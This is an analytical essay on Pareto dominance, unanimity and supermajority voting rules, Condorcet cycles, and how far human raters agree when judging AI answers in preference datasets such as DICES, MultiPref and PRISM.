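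Suppose a bridge costs 90 and is worth 60, 40 and 10 to three residents. If each pays 30, the third loses 20 and objects. If they instead pay 50, 33 and 7, all three benefit, with gains of 10, 7 and 3.

Individual payments avoid the limit in Wendel's theorem because each added person brings another feature that can be adjusted. The theorem's symmetry no longer applies, since everyone wants to pay less. If people care only about their own benefit and payment, payments that cover the cost and leave everyone better off exist exactly when the total benefit exceeds the total cost. This condition does not become harder to meet as the group grows. If half of all proposals would bring a net gain, a planner with perfect information could turn that half into Pareto improvements for any number of people.

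James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock apply the same reasoning to pollution in *The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). If a factory's smoke harms its neighbours by more than a filter would cost, the neighbours can pay for the filter through a tax, and both sides gain. Buchanan and Tullock conclude that if organizing such deals cost nothing, a rational person would always support a rule of unanimity.

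They also extend bundling to future decisions. People choosing a constitution do not know which side they will be on in later disputes, so they may accept a rule that sometimes goes against them if they expect to gain overall. Everyone could therefore agree to a rule that allows later decisions to be made without unanimous consent. This relies on the same assumption as the 800 projects, and it fails for anyone who can already tell that they belong to a permanent minority.

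Contrary to Wicksell's further conclusion, spending may be worthwhile even if no division of its cost wins unanimous approval. The resident who values the bridge at 10 may claim to value it at nothing, or may refuse to pay 7 in the hope of paying 1. Unanimous approval is good evidence that everyone expects to gain, but a failed vote may mean only that bargaining broke down. Thomas reports that Wicksell himself worried about obstruction by minorities and was willing to accept approximate unanimity.

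### Whether abundance can satisfy almost everyone

Compensating people for their consent is easier when there is more to share. Drexler (2018) argues in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that AI could make this possible on a global scale. He expects AI to automate most tasks, including research and development, and so expand productive capacity enormously. He calls the resulting range of outcomes, in which all parties gain a great deal, "Paretotopia".

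His main example has two parties who each hold half of a fixed stock of resources. If the stock grows by 50% and one party takes 90% of the new total, the other is left with 15% of the original stock instead of 50%. If the stock grows a thousandfold, a party that gets only 10% still has 200 times as much as before.

Drexler also argues that greed becomes a bad gamble as resources grow. He assumes that utility rises with the logarithm of resources, so each doubling is worth the same. Suppose a party can either accept an equal share or try to seize 90%. If the attempt fails, the party keeps what it has now. After 50% growth, an attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 41%. After thousandfold growth, the chance must be above 92%, because an equal share already provides most of the possible gain in utility. The attempt would be even less attractive if failure meant war.

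The argument does not weaken as the number of parties grows. If the total grows a thousandfold, 0.1% of it is enough to give everyone as much as they had before, whether there are two people or eight billion. The other 99.9% can be used to make them better off.

However, this shows only that everyone could have more resources. In a 2024 article of the same title, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler acknowledges that some people value status or power over others, which more production cannot give to everyone. He considers power the more serious problem. Technological change would also bring deep disruption, which he says his argument does not address.

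Drexler does not promise strict dominance either, since his definition requires only that almost everyone be better off and almost no one worse off. If 99.99% of eight billion people gained, 800,000 would still have grounds to object. His argument is good evidence that large coalitions could agree to share the gains from AI, but it is a much stronger claim that everyone would agree.

### Why nobody has made the improvement already

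In *The Pointlessness of Pareto* (1991), Guido Calabresi, a law professor at Yale, objects to the whole approach of looking for changes that would help somebody and harm nobody. He reasons that if everyone knew of such a change and could carry it out, they would do so at once. If they have not, then somebody expects to lose, or people lack the knowledge, the organization or the means to compensate the losers.

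Calabresi treats these obstacles as transaction costs, the time, money and effort needed to reach and enforce agreements, which the economist Ronald Coase had brought into economic analysis. In his view, they limit what a society can do as friction limits an engine. If so, every society is always at an undominated point, and nobody can criticize its arrangements by pointing to an available Pareto improvement.

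The conclusion is true largely by definition. Calabresi counts even the delay between discovering an improvement and adopting it as a transaction cost, so no example could refute him. In his sense, the 100 people with randomly allocated objects have no swap available until they learn one another's rankings. Someone who published the rankings would, by his definition, move the limit of what is possible, and the group would then trade until no swaps were left. But the group would gain just as much if publishing the rankings were described as helping people reach the limit instead of moving it.

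Calabresi accepts that people can discover ways to make everyone better off, and that it may be worth paying them to look, so his argument does not rule out designed improvements. It shows that a reformer who claims everyone would gain needs to explain why the change has not happened yet.

His question also exposes a weakness in the calculations above. Wendel's formula and the counts of undominated packages assume a status quo that is random with respect to people's preferences, whereas most real arrangements have survived years of bargaining. Suppose 20 people have already used up every improvement available from ten features. If an eleventh is invented and their preferences about it are also random, Wendel's formula implies a 35% chance that some change would again benefit everyone. For 100 people, the chance is about one in 40 quadrillion. A single new feature that applies equally to everyone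 can therefore make further improvements possible for a small group, but is very unlikely to do so for a large one.

Calabresi adds that most innovations create losers. The steam engine led to many accidents, and even manna from heaven would hurt farmers who sell food. Money cannot compensate someone who has died, and it may not make up for losing a way of life. He also counts moral objections and envy as losses, because ignoring them would mean deciding whose preferences matter. These examples weaken Drexler's proposal more than Wicksell's, since a tax to pay for a bridge rarely threatens anyone's way of life.

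Many economists respond to these difficulties with the Kaldor–Hicks test, which approves a change if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. Calabresi replies that if the winners never pay, some people have lost, and calling the change an improvement means weighing their losses against the winners' gains. The third view cannot use this test to avoid the problem, because a proposal dominates the status quo only if the losers actually receive compensation.

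### The cost of getting everyone to agree

Buchanan and Tullock explain in their next chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, why compensation becomes difficult in large groups. When a project needs everybody's consent, any one person can block it, so each has a reason to hide how much they want it and to hold out for a larger share of the gain. If the bridge is worth 20 more than it costs and two residents each insist on a gain of 12, the project fails even though all three could benefit.

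In a larger group, each person also feels less responsible for a failure and is less sure what the others will accept. Buchanan and Tullock expect bargaining to take more time and effort as the group grows, probably at an increasing rate. They base this on everyday experience of committees rather than on measurements, so the increase is more certain than its rate. They think rational people would eventually agree, but that the bargaining might take more time and effort than the agreement was worth.

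Swaps avoid this problem. Among 100 people with random objects, each person has on average about 25 partners with whom a swap would benefit both. Somebody who demands too much loses the swap to another partner. Under a rule of unanimity, the group can't replace a person who refuses, and Buchanan and Tullock identify this lack of alternatives as an essential difference between political and market exchange.

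They suggest making decisions in the smallest unit that covers the people affected. Fewer people then have to consent, and those who dislike the result may be able to move elsewhere. Bargaining should also be easier when members resemble one another and know what to expect. Neither remedy helps much with a decision that affects a whole country or everyone who uses the same service, unless each user can have different settings.

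A more recent suggestion is to let AI systems do the bargaining. *Positive visions for AI* predicts that agents negotiating with one another will make agreements among many parties much easier, because finding partners, working out terms and checking compliance now take so much human time. This could make many swaps and small group deals practical, and it would help a designer discover people's preferred directions. It would not by itself remove the reason for holding out, because under unanimity one refusal still denies the group the whole gain. An agent that bargains well for its owner may therefore demand a large share of that gain.

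## What is gained and lost by relaxing unanimity

Supporters of the fourth view doubt that one refusal should outweigh a million consents. They value Pareto dominance for the broad agreement behind it, and a near-unanimity rule keeps most of that agreement. Under a 99% rule, for example, a narrow majority cannot impose its wishes, and one person's mistake cannot block a change. The rule also weakens the hold-outs who worried Buchanan and Tullock, because someone who demands most of the gain from a bridge has little power if the other 99% can build it anyway.

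When tastes overlap, a rule that requires less than unanimity ranks far more pairs of options than Pareto dominance does. But it can rank options in a circle (A over B, B over C, and C over A), and it lets the group overrule some of its members.

### How many more pairs the rule decides

Relaxing unanimity hardly helps a large group settle a choice if its members' preferences are independent. The share of people who prefer one option to the other then averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), which is 5 percentage points for 100 people and 0.05 points for a million. A rule requiring 60% support settles 75% of pairs for ten people, but only 6% for 100 people and about three in ten billion for 1,000.

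When people have tastes in common, support shares vary from pair to pair, and a rule that requires less than unanimity can decide some pairs even in a large population. Suppose the shares are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, as in the one-factor normal model with an agreement rate of two-thirds. A rule with threshold q decides a pair if the support share is at least q or at most 1 − q, so it decides a fraction 2(1 − q) of pairs. In any large population, that is 20% for a 90% rule and 2% for a 99% rule. Under unanimity, the fraction shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

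The table applies the same model to a million people.

| Agreement rate | Pairs decided by unanimity | By a 99% rule | By a 90% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 67% | 0.0002% | 2% | 20% |
| 75% | 0.2% | 13% | 41% |
| 86% | 11% | 44% | 67% |

The last two columns are also much less sensitive to random answers than the first. If one person in 1,000 answers each question at random, unanimity among a million people becomes practically impossible, but the 2% in the table falls only to 1.9%. Researchers can also check whether a pair meets the threshold, because a survey of 1,000 people measures 90% support to within about two percentage points.

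How much a given threshold helps depends on how dissent is distributed. If 85% of people rank all the options in one order and 15% in the reverse order, a rule requiring 90% agreement ranks no pair of options. If the split is 99.9% to 0.1%, a 99% rule ranks every pair, and the group can discard the option that 99.9% of its members rank last, which it couldn't do under unanimity.

A group can choose a winner only if one option beats every rival with the required share of votes. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (Caizergues, de Panafieu and colleagues, 2025) calculates the chance of this when voters draw their rankings independently from a common distribution, which may favour some options. If an option's expected support is below the threshold against even one rival, its chance of beating them all shrinks exponentially as the electorate grows. If its expected support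 is above the threshold against every rival, that chance approaches 1. Unanimity requires 100% support, so the second case cannot occur in an electorate where some voters regularly dissent.

### How near-unanimous votes can form a cycle

Dominance never ranks options in a circle, but a near-unanimity rule can, because different people may dissent on different pairs.

Suppose four people are dividing 100 coins and consider four divisions:

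| Division | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| b | 20 | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| c | 30 | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| d | 40 | 10 | 20 | 30 |

A move from a to b gives three people ten more coins each and costs the fourth person 30. The moves from b to c, from c to d and from d back to a do the same, each with a different loser. A rule that requires 75% support therefore approves all four moves, and the group ends up where it began. With 100 people and 100 different amounts, every move in the same construction has 99% support.

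*How likely are Condorcet cycles in supermajorities?* (MacIver, 2017) describes how rotating a ranking of m options produces a cycle in which each option beats the next with (m − 1)/m of the vote. No threshold below 100% therefore prevents cycles for every number of options.

Any threshold above (m − 1)/m prevents cycles among m options. In a cycle of m links, fewer than 1/m of the people would dissent on each link, so the dissenters together would be fewer than the whole group. At least one person would then agree with every link, which is impossible because that person's own ranking would be circular. Shorter cycles are impossible for the same reason. A 90% rule therefore prevents cycles among up to nine options, and a 99% rule among up to 99.

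Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, proved that the same threshold determines whether a stable choice is guaranteed. At least one option is undefeated, whatever people's rankings, exactly when the number of votes needed to defeat an option exceeds n(m − 1)/m. Otherwise every option can be defeated, as happens with Ines, Jon and Kim under a two-thirds rule. Because a beats c, c beats b, b beats a, and a also beats d, the rule eliminates all four options, whereas dominance eliminated only d.

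A better-designed rule cannot entirely avoid this problem. *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules* (Blair and Pollak, 1982) shows that when there are more options than people, every rule that satisfies Arrow's conditions and never produces cycles gives somebody a veto over at least some pairs of options. This result applies to a small committee designing a complex policy, but not to a large electorate choosing from a short list.

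### How common the cycles are

Balasko and Crès (1997), in *The Probability of Condorcet Cycles and Super-Majority Rules*, concluded that cycles become rare once the threshold exceeds 53%. Their model treats every way of dividing the population among the possible rankings as equally likely. MacIver objects that their upper limit on the probability of a cycle is above 1, and therefore uninformative, for three, four or five options. When he simulated the model, about 6% of elections with three options had a majority cycle, and a quarter of those cycles survived a 54% threshold. The threshold had to reach 59% to reduce the frequency of cycles to one in 1,000 elections.

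For long lists of options, the scarcity of cycles offers no real reassurance, because the rule avoids them by deciding almost nothing. Tovey (1997), in *Probabilities of preferences and cycles with super majority rules*, found that the cycles disappear "for the disappointing reason that preferences are rare". Ten options have 3.6 million possible rankings, and when the model spreads a population across so many, nearly every pair splits close to 50–50.

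Evidence from real voters is more encouraging. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries to reconstruct voters' rankings of parties or candidates. They found no robust case of a majority cycle that left an election without a winner. The one apparent case, Peru's 2011 presidential election, disappeared when they weighted respondents by their voting behaviour. Any cycle under a 90% rule is also a cycle under majority rule, so cycles should be even rarer at higher thresholds.

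These voters, however, were judging a handful of parties, and left–right politics gives such judgements a common structure. Dividing money is different. Crès and Tvede (2025) point out in *Existence of majority equilibria with non-ordered preferences* that for any division of a cake among self-interested people, there is another that all but one of them would prefer. MacIver adds that candidates may be chosen to manipulate the electorate. A near-unanimity rule is thus safest for a short list of options that nobody designed to exploit it, and least safe when people can keep proposing new ways to divide something.

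Even without manipulation, relaxing unanimity by one person can rule out every option when the list is very long. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Winning in the Limit* that if preferences are independent and the list is long enough for the size of the group, then in almost every election, each option has an alternative that everyone, or everyone but one person, prefers to it. For 1,000 people, such a list would be far too long to write down.

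Lin and colleagues also find that a shortlist can succeed when no single option does. With enough people and options, there is very probably a set of 11 options such that, for every option left out, at least 90% of people prefer something in the set to it. They build the set from options that suit different groups of voters. This helps a group that can offer several versions of a service, but not a group that must choose a single law.

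### Policies with many adjustable features

Greenberg also covered policies that vary continuously, such as a bus service with an adjustable fare and frequency. With d adjustable features, a stable policy is guaranteed exactly when replacing a policy requires the votes of more than d/(d + 1) of the group. He assumed that the available policies form a bounded region without gaps or dents, that preferences change smoothly, and that no one ranks a mixture of two policies below both of them.

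Guaranteeing a stable policy requires a majority of more than two-thirds when policies have two features, and more than 91% when they have ten. With 99 features, even a 99% rule could leave every policy open to replacement. Extra features make it easier to design a change that benefits everyone, but under a supermajority rule they make stability harder to guarantee.

This is a worst case over all possible preferences. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) extended the pair's 1988 result and showed that, under certain conditions, a 64% rule is enough however many features there are. Under that rule, no rival can defeat the favourite policy of the mean voter, whose characteristics are the average of everyone's.

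Suppose each person has an ideal policy and prefers policies closer to it. A flat boundary then separates everyone who prefers a given rival policy to the average ideal from the average ideal itself. If the ideals are spread evenly over a convex region and policies have d features, at most 1 − (d/(d + 1))<sup>d</sup> of the people can prefer the rival. This limit is 50% for one feature and 56% for two, and it never exceeds 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2%, however many features there are.

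Besides distance-based preferences, the result requires a certain spread of opinion, which Crès and Tvede describe as a broad class of concave distributions. Roughly, this means that support thins out from a common centre instead of gathering in separate camps. Dividing coins violates this condition, because each person's ideal is to have all the coins and those ideals lie at opposite corners. The 64% figure therefore applies to a society whose members differ by degrees, but not to one with several hostile blocs.

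A 90% rule preserves a status quo that only 11% of people support, so a stable policy need not be popular. Pongou and Tondji (2020), in *Political Design Meets Policy Complexity*, therefore look for the lowest threshold that still guarantees stability. They find that if a single vote decides between the status quo and a challenger, this threshold rises towards unanimity as options or features multiply. But if sponsors can amend or withdraw a proposal before the final vote, and nobody is indifferent between options, a simple majority is enough at any level of complexity. Greenberg's high thresholds thus result from one-shot voting as well as from disagreement.

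### When somebody cannot compare the options

*The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (Sakamoto, 2024) shows that relaxing unanimity only for people who have no objection can still produce a cycle if some people cannot compare the options. The paper's principle ranks x above y when all but one person prefer x and the remaining person does not prefer y.

He applies it to choices that affect who exists, such as road-safety or public-health policies that change how many people die. Someone who does not exist under one of the options has no preference between them. The table shows his construction for three people. Higher numbers mean better lives, and a dash means the person does not exist.

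| State | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| v | 4 | 2 | – |
| w | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| x | 2 | – | 4 |
| y | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| z | – | 4 | 2 |

Each state is better than the next for two people, and the third person exists in only one of the two states. The principle therefore ranks u above v, v above w, and so on down to z. But z is better than u for persons 2 and 3, and person 1 does not exist in z, so the principle also ranks z above u.

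A loss can go uncounted when the person who bears it doesn't exist in an intermediate outcome. Person 3 falls from 5 in w to 1 in u, but neither the step from w to v nor the step from v to u counts as a loss, because person 3 is absent from v. Comparing w directly with u would show the loss.

The result does not apply to a fixed group whose members can compare every pair. The remaining person must be indifferent or agree with the others, so the principle is ordinary dominance, which cannot produce cycles. But Sakamoto shows that the problem also arises outside population policy when people have incomplete preferences, such as someone who cannot say whether a scholar's career is better than an artist's. A group that treats "I can't compare these" as consent may therefore make choices that form a cycle without ever acting against a stated objection.

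All the solutions Sakamoto considers have serious drawbacks. One is to fix a level of well-being above which a life counts as better than non-existence. If that level is low, a huge population living barely above it can rank above a smaller, flourishing one. Another is to leave such pairs unranked, but then any one person's non-existence can block a ranking.

### How engineers arrived at voting rules

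Researchers in many-objective optimization faced the same problem when most of their designs were undominated. Several of the remedies they tried amount to voting rules, with criteria as voters. Corne and Knowles (2007) compared them in *Techniques for Highly Multiobjective Optimisation*.

| Method | How it ranks designs | Counterpart among people |
|---|---|---|
| Favour relation | One design beats another if it is better on more criteria than it is worse | Majority rule |
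| Average ranking | Adds up a design's rank on every criterion | Borda count |
| k-optimality | Finds the smallest number z such that the design is undominated on every set of z criteria | Near-unanimity rule |
| Summed scores | Adds up a design's scores, scaled to a common range | Adding up utilities |

When there are no ties, k-optimality matches near-unanimity exactly. A rival dominates a design on some set of z criteria if and only if it is better on at least z of all the criteria, so the method finds the lowest z at which no rival beats the design.

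Like majority rule, the favour relation can produce cycles. Corne and Knowles give an example of four designs, scored on six criteria, in which each design is favoured over the next and the last is favoured over the first. The usual remedy is to give all the designs in a cycle the same rank. In Corne and Knowles's trials with random populations of 50, the favour relation rarely separated designs much, especially with many criteria.

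Average ranking cannot produce a cycle because it gives every option a number. In the example of Ines, Jon and Kim, option a has ranks 2, 3 and 1, for a total of 6. The totals for b, c and d are 7, 8 and 9, so a wins. But the totals depend on which other options are on the list. If d is removed, a, b and c tie at 6, even though all three people rank d below a.

Corne and Knowles ran each method 20 times on route-planning and job-scheduling problems with 5, 10, 15 and 20 criteria, at five levels of conflict between the criteria. Average ranking, restricted to undominated designs, came first in 19 of the 20 route-planning settings. In the remaining setting, which had 20 strongly conflicting criteria, no method beat random search. Results for scheduling were similar, with more failures at high conflict. In most cases k-optimality came second. The favour relation did fairly well with five criteria,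 but it did worse than choosing parents at random on route planning with ten criteria.

Summed scores also did worse than random choice in many settings. Corne and Knowles suggest that adding scores draws the search towards compromises in the middle of the Pareto front, which make up less of the front as criteria multiply. They compared methods by how much of one's results the other's matched or beat. Their experiments therefore show which ranking helps a search find good designs, but not whether people would be happier with a Borda winner.

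Other researchers have loosened dominance itself, so that a large gain on one criterion can outweigh a small loss on another. In the earlier car example, a buyer who accepts the BMW's slightly lower speed for its much lower price can cross off the Ferrari, but this removes the fastest car from the list. Loosened rules tend to remove such extreme options first. Ruppert, Aleksandrova and Engel (2021), in *𝑘-Pareto Optimality for Many-Objective Genetic Optimization*, repeat a warning from earlier work that these rules can make it harder to maintain a varied population.

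Ruppert and colleagues ranked designs by their estimated chance of being dominated. They estimated the chance that another design is better on each criterion, then multiplied these chances together. On knapsack problems with 25 criteria, this method scored 30% higher than NSGA-II on a combined measure of quality and variety, but it did slightly worse with five to eight criteria. Counting how many designs actually dominate each one made almost no difference. So relaxing dominance doesn't always reduce variety, but the effect depends on the method.

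### The people who are overruled

For a group of people, the extreme options that a looser rule removes may be those a minority most wants. A 99% rule can overrule 10,000 people in a population of a million, however much they lose. It would approve a plan that gives 99 people one coin each and takes 1,000 coins from the hundredth. Unanimity would protect that person, and critics of relaxing it see this protection as its whole purpose.

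Defenders of a lower threshold reply that unanimity overrules people too. If one person blocks a change that 999,999 others want, the others have to live with the status quo. Buchanan and Tullock argue that as the share of people who must agree rises, bargaining takes more time and effort, but people suffer less harm from decisions that others impose on them. In their account, the combined burden is lowest at some majority short of unanimity.

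*The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority* (2026) points out that this conclusion depends on the shape of the cost curves. If the total cost curve bends the other way, its lowest point is at one end, so either unanimity is best or people should act privately instead of collectively. Unanimity could be best, for example, if the gravest harms fell on tiny minorities, because expected harm would then hardly decline until the rule protected everyone.

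Many institutions respond by requiring broader agreement when the stakes are higher. Pongou and Tondji quote Rousseau's advice that the graver the question, the closer the vote should come to unanimity. They note that the European Union requires unanimity on particularly sensitive issues and a simple or qualified majority on technical ones. This limits the damage from overruling people if the group can agree on which questions are grave.

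A threshold can also be met even if the same people lose every time. Suppose a million people take 100 decisions, each with 99% support. If the dissenters are a new random 1% each time, each person loses once on average, and the chance that anyone loses ten or more times is only about 8%. If the dissenters are always the same, 10,000 people lose all 100 times. The vote totals are the same in both cases, but everyone can reasonably expect to gain from the rule over time only in the first case.

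## How far people agree about what an AI should say

A large group whose tastes overlap can still agree on which of two options is better, but only for pairs where almost nobody dissents. AI systems are a good place to look for such pairs because one model may answer millions of people, and developers regularly pay people to judge its answers in order to train it to give the kind people prefer.

These ratings show that people agree about AI answers much more often than they would if their preferences were independent, but even groups of four disagree on many pairs of answers. The ratings do not show whether a million people would agree on even one pair, because few studies have enough raters per answer to detect rare dissent, and some of the dissent they record is error.

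### Ratings of the same answers by several people

Many preference datasets cannot be used to measure agreement because only one person judges each answer. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 people talked to AI models, often about values and controversies, and scored the replies, but each prompt had only one rater, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025).

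Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 Americans read the same 350 chatbot conversations, in which somebody had tried to provoke an unsafe reply. Each rater answered 16 questions about each conversation, covering harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a single "yes" counted as rating it unsafe. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, which left 104 ratings per conversation. A second part of the dataset has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from raters in India and the United States.

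In the smaller part, just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". If every conversation had received this mix, two raters would have agreed 47% of the time (0.60² + 0.33² + 0.06²). Agreement is higher if the mix varies between conversations, so 47% is a minimum.

DICES raters judged one reply at a time, but dominance depends on which of two options people prefer. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets of paired answers, mostly to requests from real users. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of 10,000 pairs, and they disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of them. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored both answers in each of 12,000 pairs for helpfulness, and they disagreed about which was better in 24%.

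Zhang, Wang and colleagues did not count a clash if all the raters were indifferent or had only slight preferences. Under Pareto dominance, even slight opposing preferences make a pair incomparable, so at most 61% of MultiPref's pairs were comparable for their four raters, and at most 76% of HelpSteer2's. If four people's preferences were independent and had no ties, 12.5% of pairs would be comparable.

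In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), raters compared 1,350 pairs of answers from AI agents that handle personal information, and two raters gave the same preference 78.1% of the time. *STABLEVAL* (2026) reports 84.4% agreement on ConvAbuse, a set of 2,894 chatbot exchanges that eight people labelled for abuse. Everyone who labelled an exchange agreed in 78.4% of cases.

| Dataset | Task | Items | Raters per item | Agreement of two raters | Items with no opposed ratings |
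|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, smaller part | Is the conversation unsafe? | 350 | 104 | at least 47% | not published |
| MultiPref | Which answer is better? | 10,000 | 4 | not published | at most 61% |
| HelpSteer2 | How helpful is each answer? | 12,000 | 3–5 | not published | at most 76% |
| PrivacyAlign | Which answer is better? | 1,350 | 2.6 on average | 78.1% | about 67% for three raters (calculated) |
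| ConvAbuse | Is the exchange abusive? | 2,894 | 3.3 on average | 84.4% | 78.4% |

Studies with more raters have mostly chosen questions likely to divide people. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 people compare each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. The raters often disagreed, and on some pairs their votes were spread almost evenly from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other.

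*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four answers to questions about contested values, with roughly 17 people per question. The researchers then turned the participants' criteria for a good answer into a score. In a follow-up with new answers, this score predicted which of two answers a person would prefer only a little over 60% of the time. It matched the crowd's average ranking on about 75% of pairs, so much of its error in predicting individual preferences probably comes from differences between people.

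Zhang, Milli and colleagues ran the largest survey, with 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose a favourite from four answers to each, so about 5,000 people judged each prompt. Within every country, people differed widely on whether they preferred traditional or secular answers, and on whether they preferred answers that stressed security or self-expression. Differences between countries were small by comparison. The same team's Community Alignment dataset has 2,582 prompts with at least ten raters each.

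### Ties and acceptable answers

An ordinary agreement rate can overstate the conflict that matters for Pareto dominance, because it counts two people as disagreeing when one sees a tie and the other has a preference. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared research ideas produced by AI systems. Two people gave the same verdict only 44% of the time, but they contradicted each other only 10% of the time. In the other 46% of cases, one saw a tie and the other preferred one idea. The 10% is the relevant figure because only contradictions can block dominance.

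When people have to choose one answer, they can't record a tie. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysians marked each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people judging each of 107 prompts. On 79% of prompts, at least two of the answers were each acceptable to at least two of the three people. These prompts could have looked divisive if each person had been allowed to pick only one favourite.

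A person may find two answers acceptable and still prefer one. So Chua and colleagues' result is good evidence that a group can often find an answer most members will tolerate, but it provides little evidence of how many pairs of answers are comparable.

Recording only favourites also loses information. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) points out that Community Alignment shows which of four answers a person liked best but not how they ranked the other three. Two answers are incomparable if each is somebody's favourite, and an answer that everyone picks dominates the rest. If nobody picks either of two answers, the data don't show whether one dominates the other.

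### Which answers divide people

People largely agree when one answer is plainly worse. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored the same 300 AI answers, and the average correlation between two people's scores was 0.967. If the scores followed a normal distribution, two people would rank about 92% of random pairs of answers the same way.

Style causes more disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues read samples of the disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and assigned one or more causes to each. The table lists the main causes.

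| Cause of the clash | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Factual and other errors | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

Errors appear here because raters may miss a mistake or disagree about how much it matters. The percentages depend on what each dataset contains, so they don't measure how likely each kind of answer is to divide people. The HelpSteer2 sample had no clashes between two refusals, perhaps because the dataset contains few such pairs.

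Factual questions can also have two defensible answers. Chua and colleagues give the example of Malaysia's independence, which can be dated to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

People disagree more about what is harmful, and so about what an AI should refuse, when the harm is neither trivial nor extreme. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the same 150 requests from 0 (benign) to 100 (most harmful). Ratings varied most for requests in the middle-to-high range, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often mentions in cases of self-harm. Experts and the public may also have different thresholds for harm. In DICES, a safety expert's verdict differed from the majority's on 34% of conversations. In nearly all of these, the expert called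 the conversation unsafe and most raters did not.

People want an AI to do incompatible things on politics and religion. For a CoVal question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was that the model should avoid religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was that it should explain the Islamic context, so no answer can satisfy both.

Neutral wording may have broad support, but not from everyone. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) cites a study in which people preferred more neutral answers, although they also perceived a left-wing slant in many models. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) notes that adding one side's view to an answer may lower the other side's approval, which makes it harder to write an answer that everyone prefers.

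All these findings depend on the requests and answers the researchers chose. OpenAI, which ran the CoVal study, chose scenarios where the ideal answer may be subjective and wrote three of the four answers to reflect different realistic opinions. Li and colleagues selected borderline requests. People probably agree more about ordinary requests.

But ordinary datasets may also understate conflict, because AI models tend to give similar answers and raters can't show a preference for an answer they never see. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that when a model produced four answers independently, 60–80% of sets contained no answer expressing traditional values or none that stressed security.

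### Values, unclear tasks and mistakes

If people disagree about a pair of answers only because someone made a mistake, the pair may still be comparable under Pareto dominance. The best way to find out is to ask the same people again. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that repeated judgements can distinguish disagreement caused by an ambiguous item from disagreement caused by a rater's stable leanings, a difference between groups, or a change of context.

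For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of answers and repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same answer as before 68% of the time. This rate was 74% for pairs where they had first called one answer much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better.

With only 75 comparisons, these rates are imprecise, but they suggest that error could explain much of the disagreement. If each judgement had a 20% chance of being flipped by random error, a person would repeat their own choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Two people with identical tastes would agree equally often, so an agreement rate of 68% would be consistent with no real disagreement.

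In other tasks, people disagree with one another but are consistent in their own judgements. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. Agreement between raters was modest, but when they saw a pair again after a long delay and in reverse order, no score changed by more than one point. Their disagreement was mostly a stable difference in judgement. Because they were judging similarity, this does not show that preferences are equally stable.

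Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for inconsistency in data of the kind used for RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings. In PRISM, they found 44 cases where the same person had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They sorted these by likely cause:

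- In 25 cases, the person probably had no real opinion. One rater gave the reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.
- In 14, the person seemed to form a view on the spot. A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.
- In four, the person had apparently misread the exchange or misunderstood the task.
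- In one, the person seemed to have a genuine view that was not yet settled.

Because Ghafouri and colleagues selected these cases for their inconsistency, the counts don't show how common each cause is among all ratings. In a broader check, when the same person in *PluriHarms* rated two requests with the same meaning but different wording, the scores differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One rater gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor.

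Raters' mistakes can bias the overall result instead of cancelling out. In *PluriHarms*, the less consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests.

Checking whether raters repeat their answers can't show whether they understand the question the same way, though. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting. Both could repeat their answers perfectly, yet disagree partly because the question was unclear. To find that out, researchers would have to ask raters what they meant.

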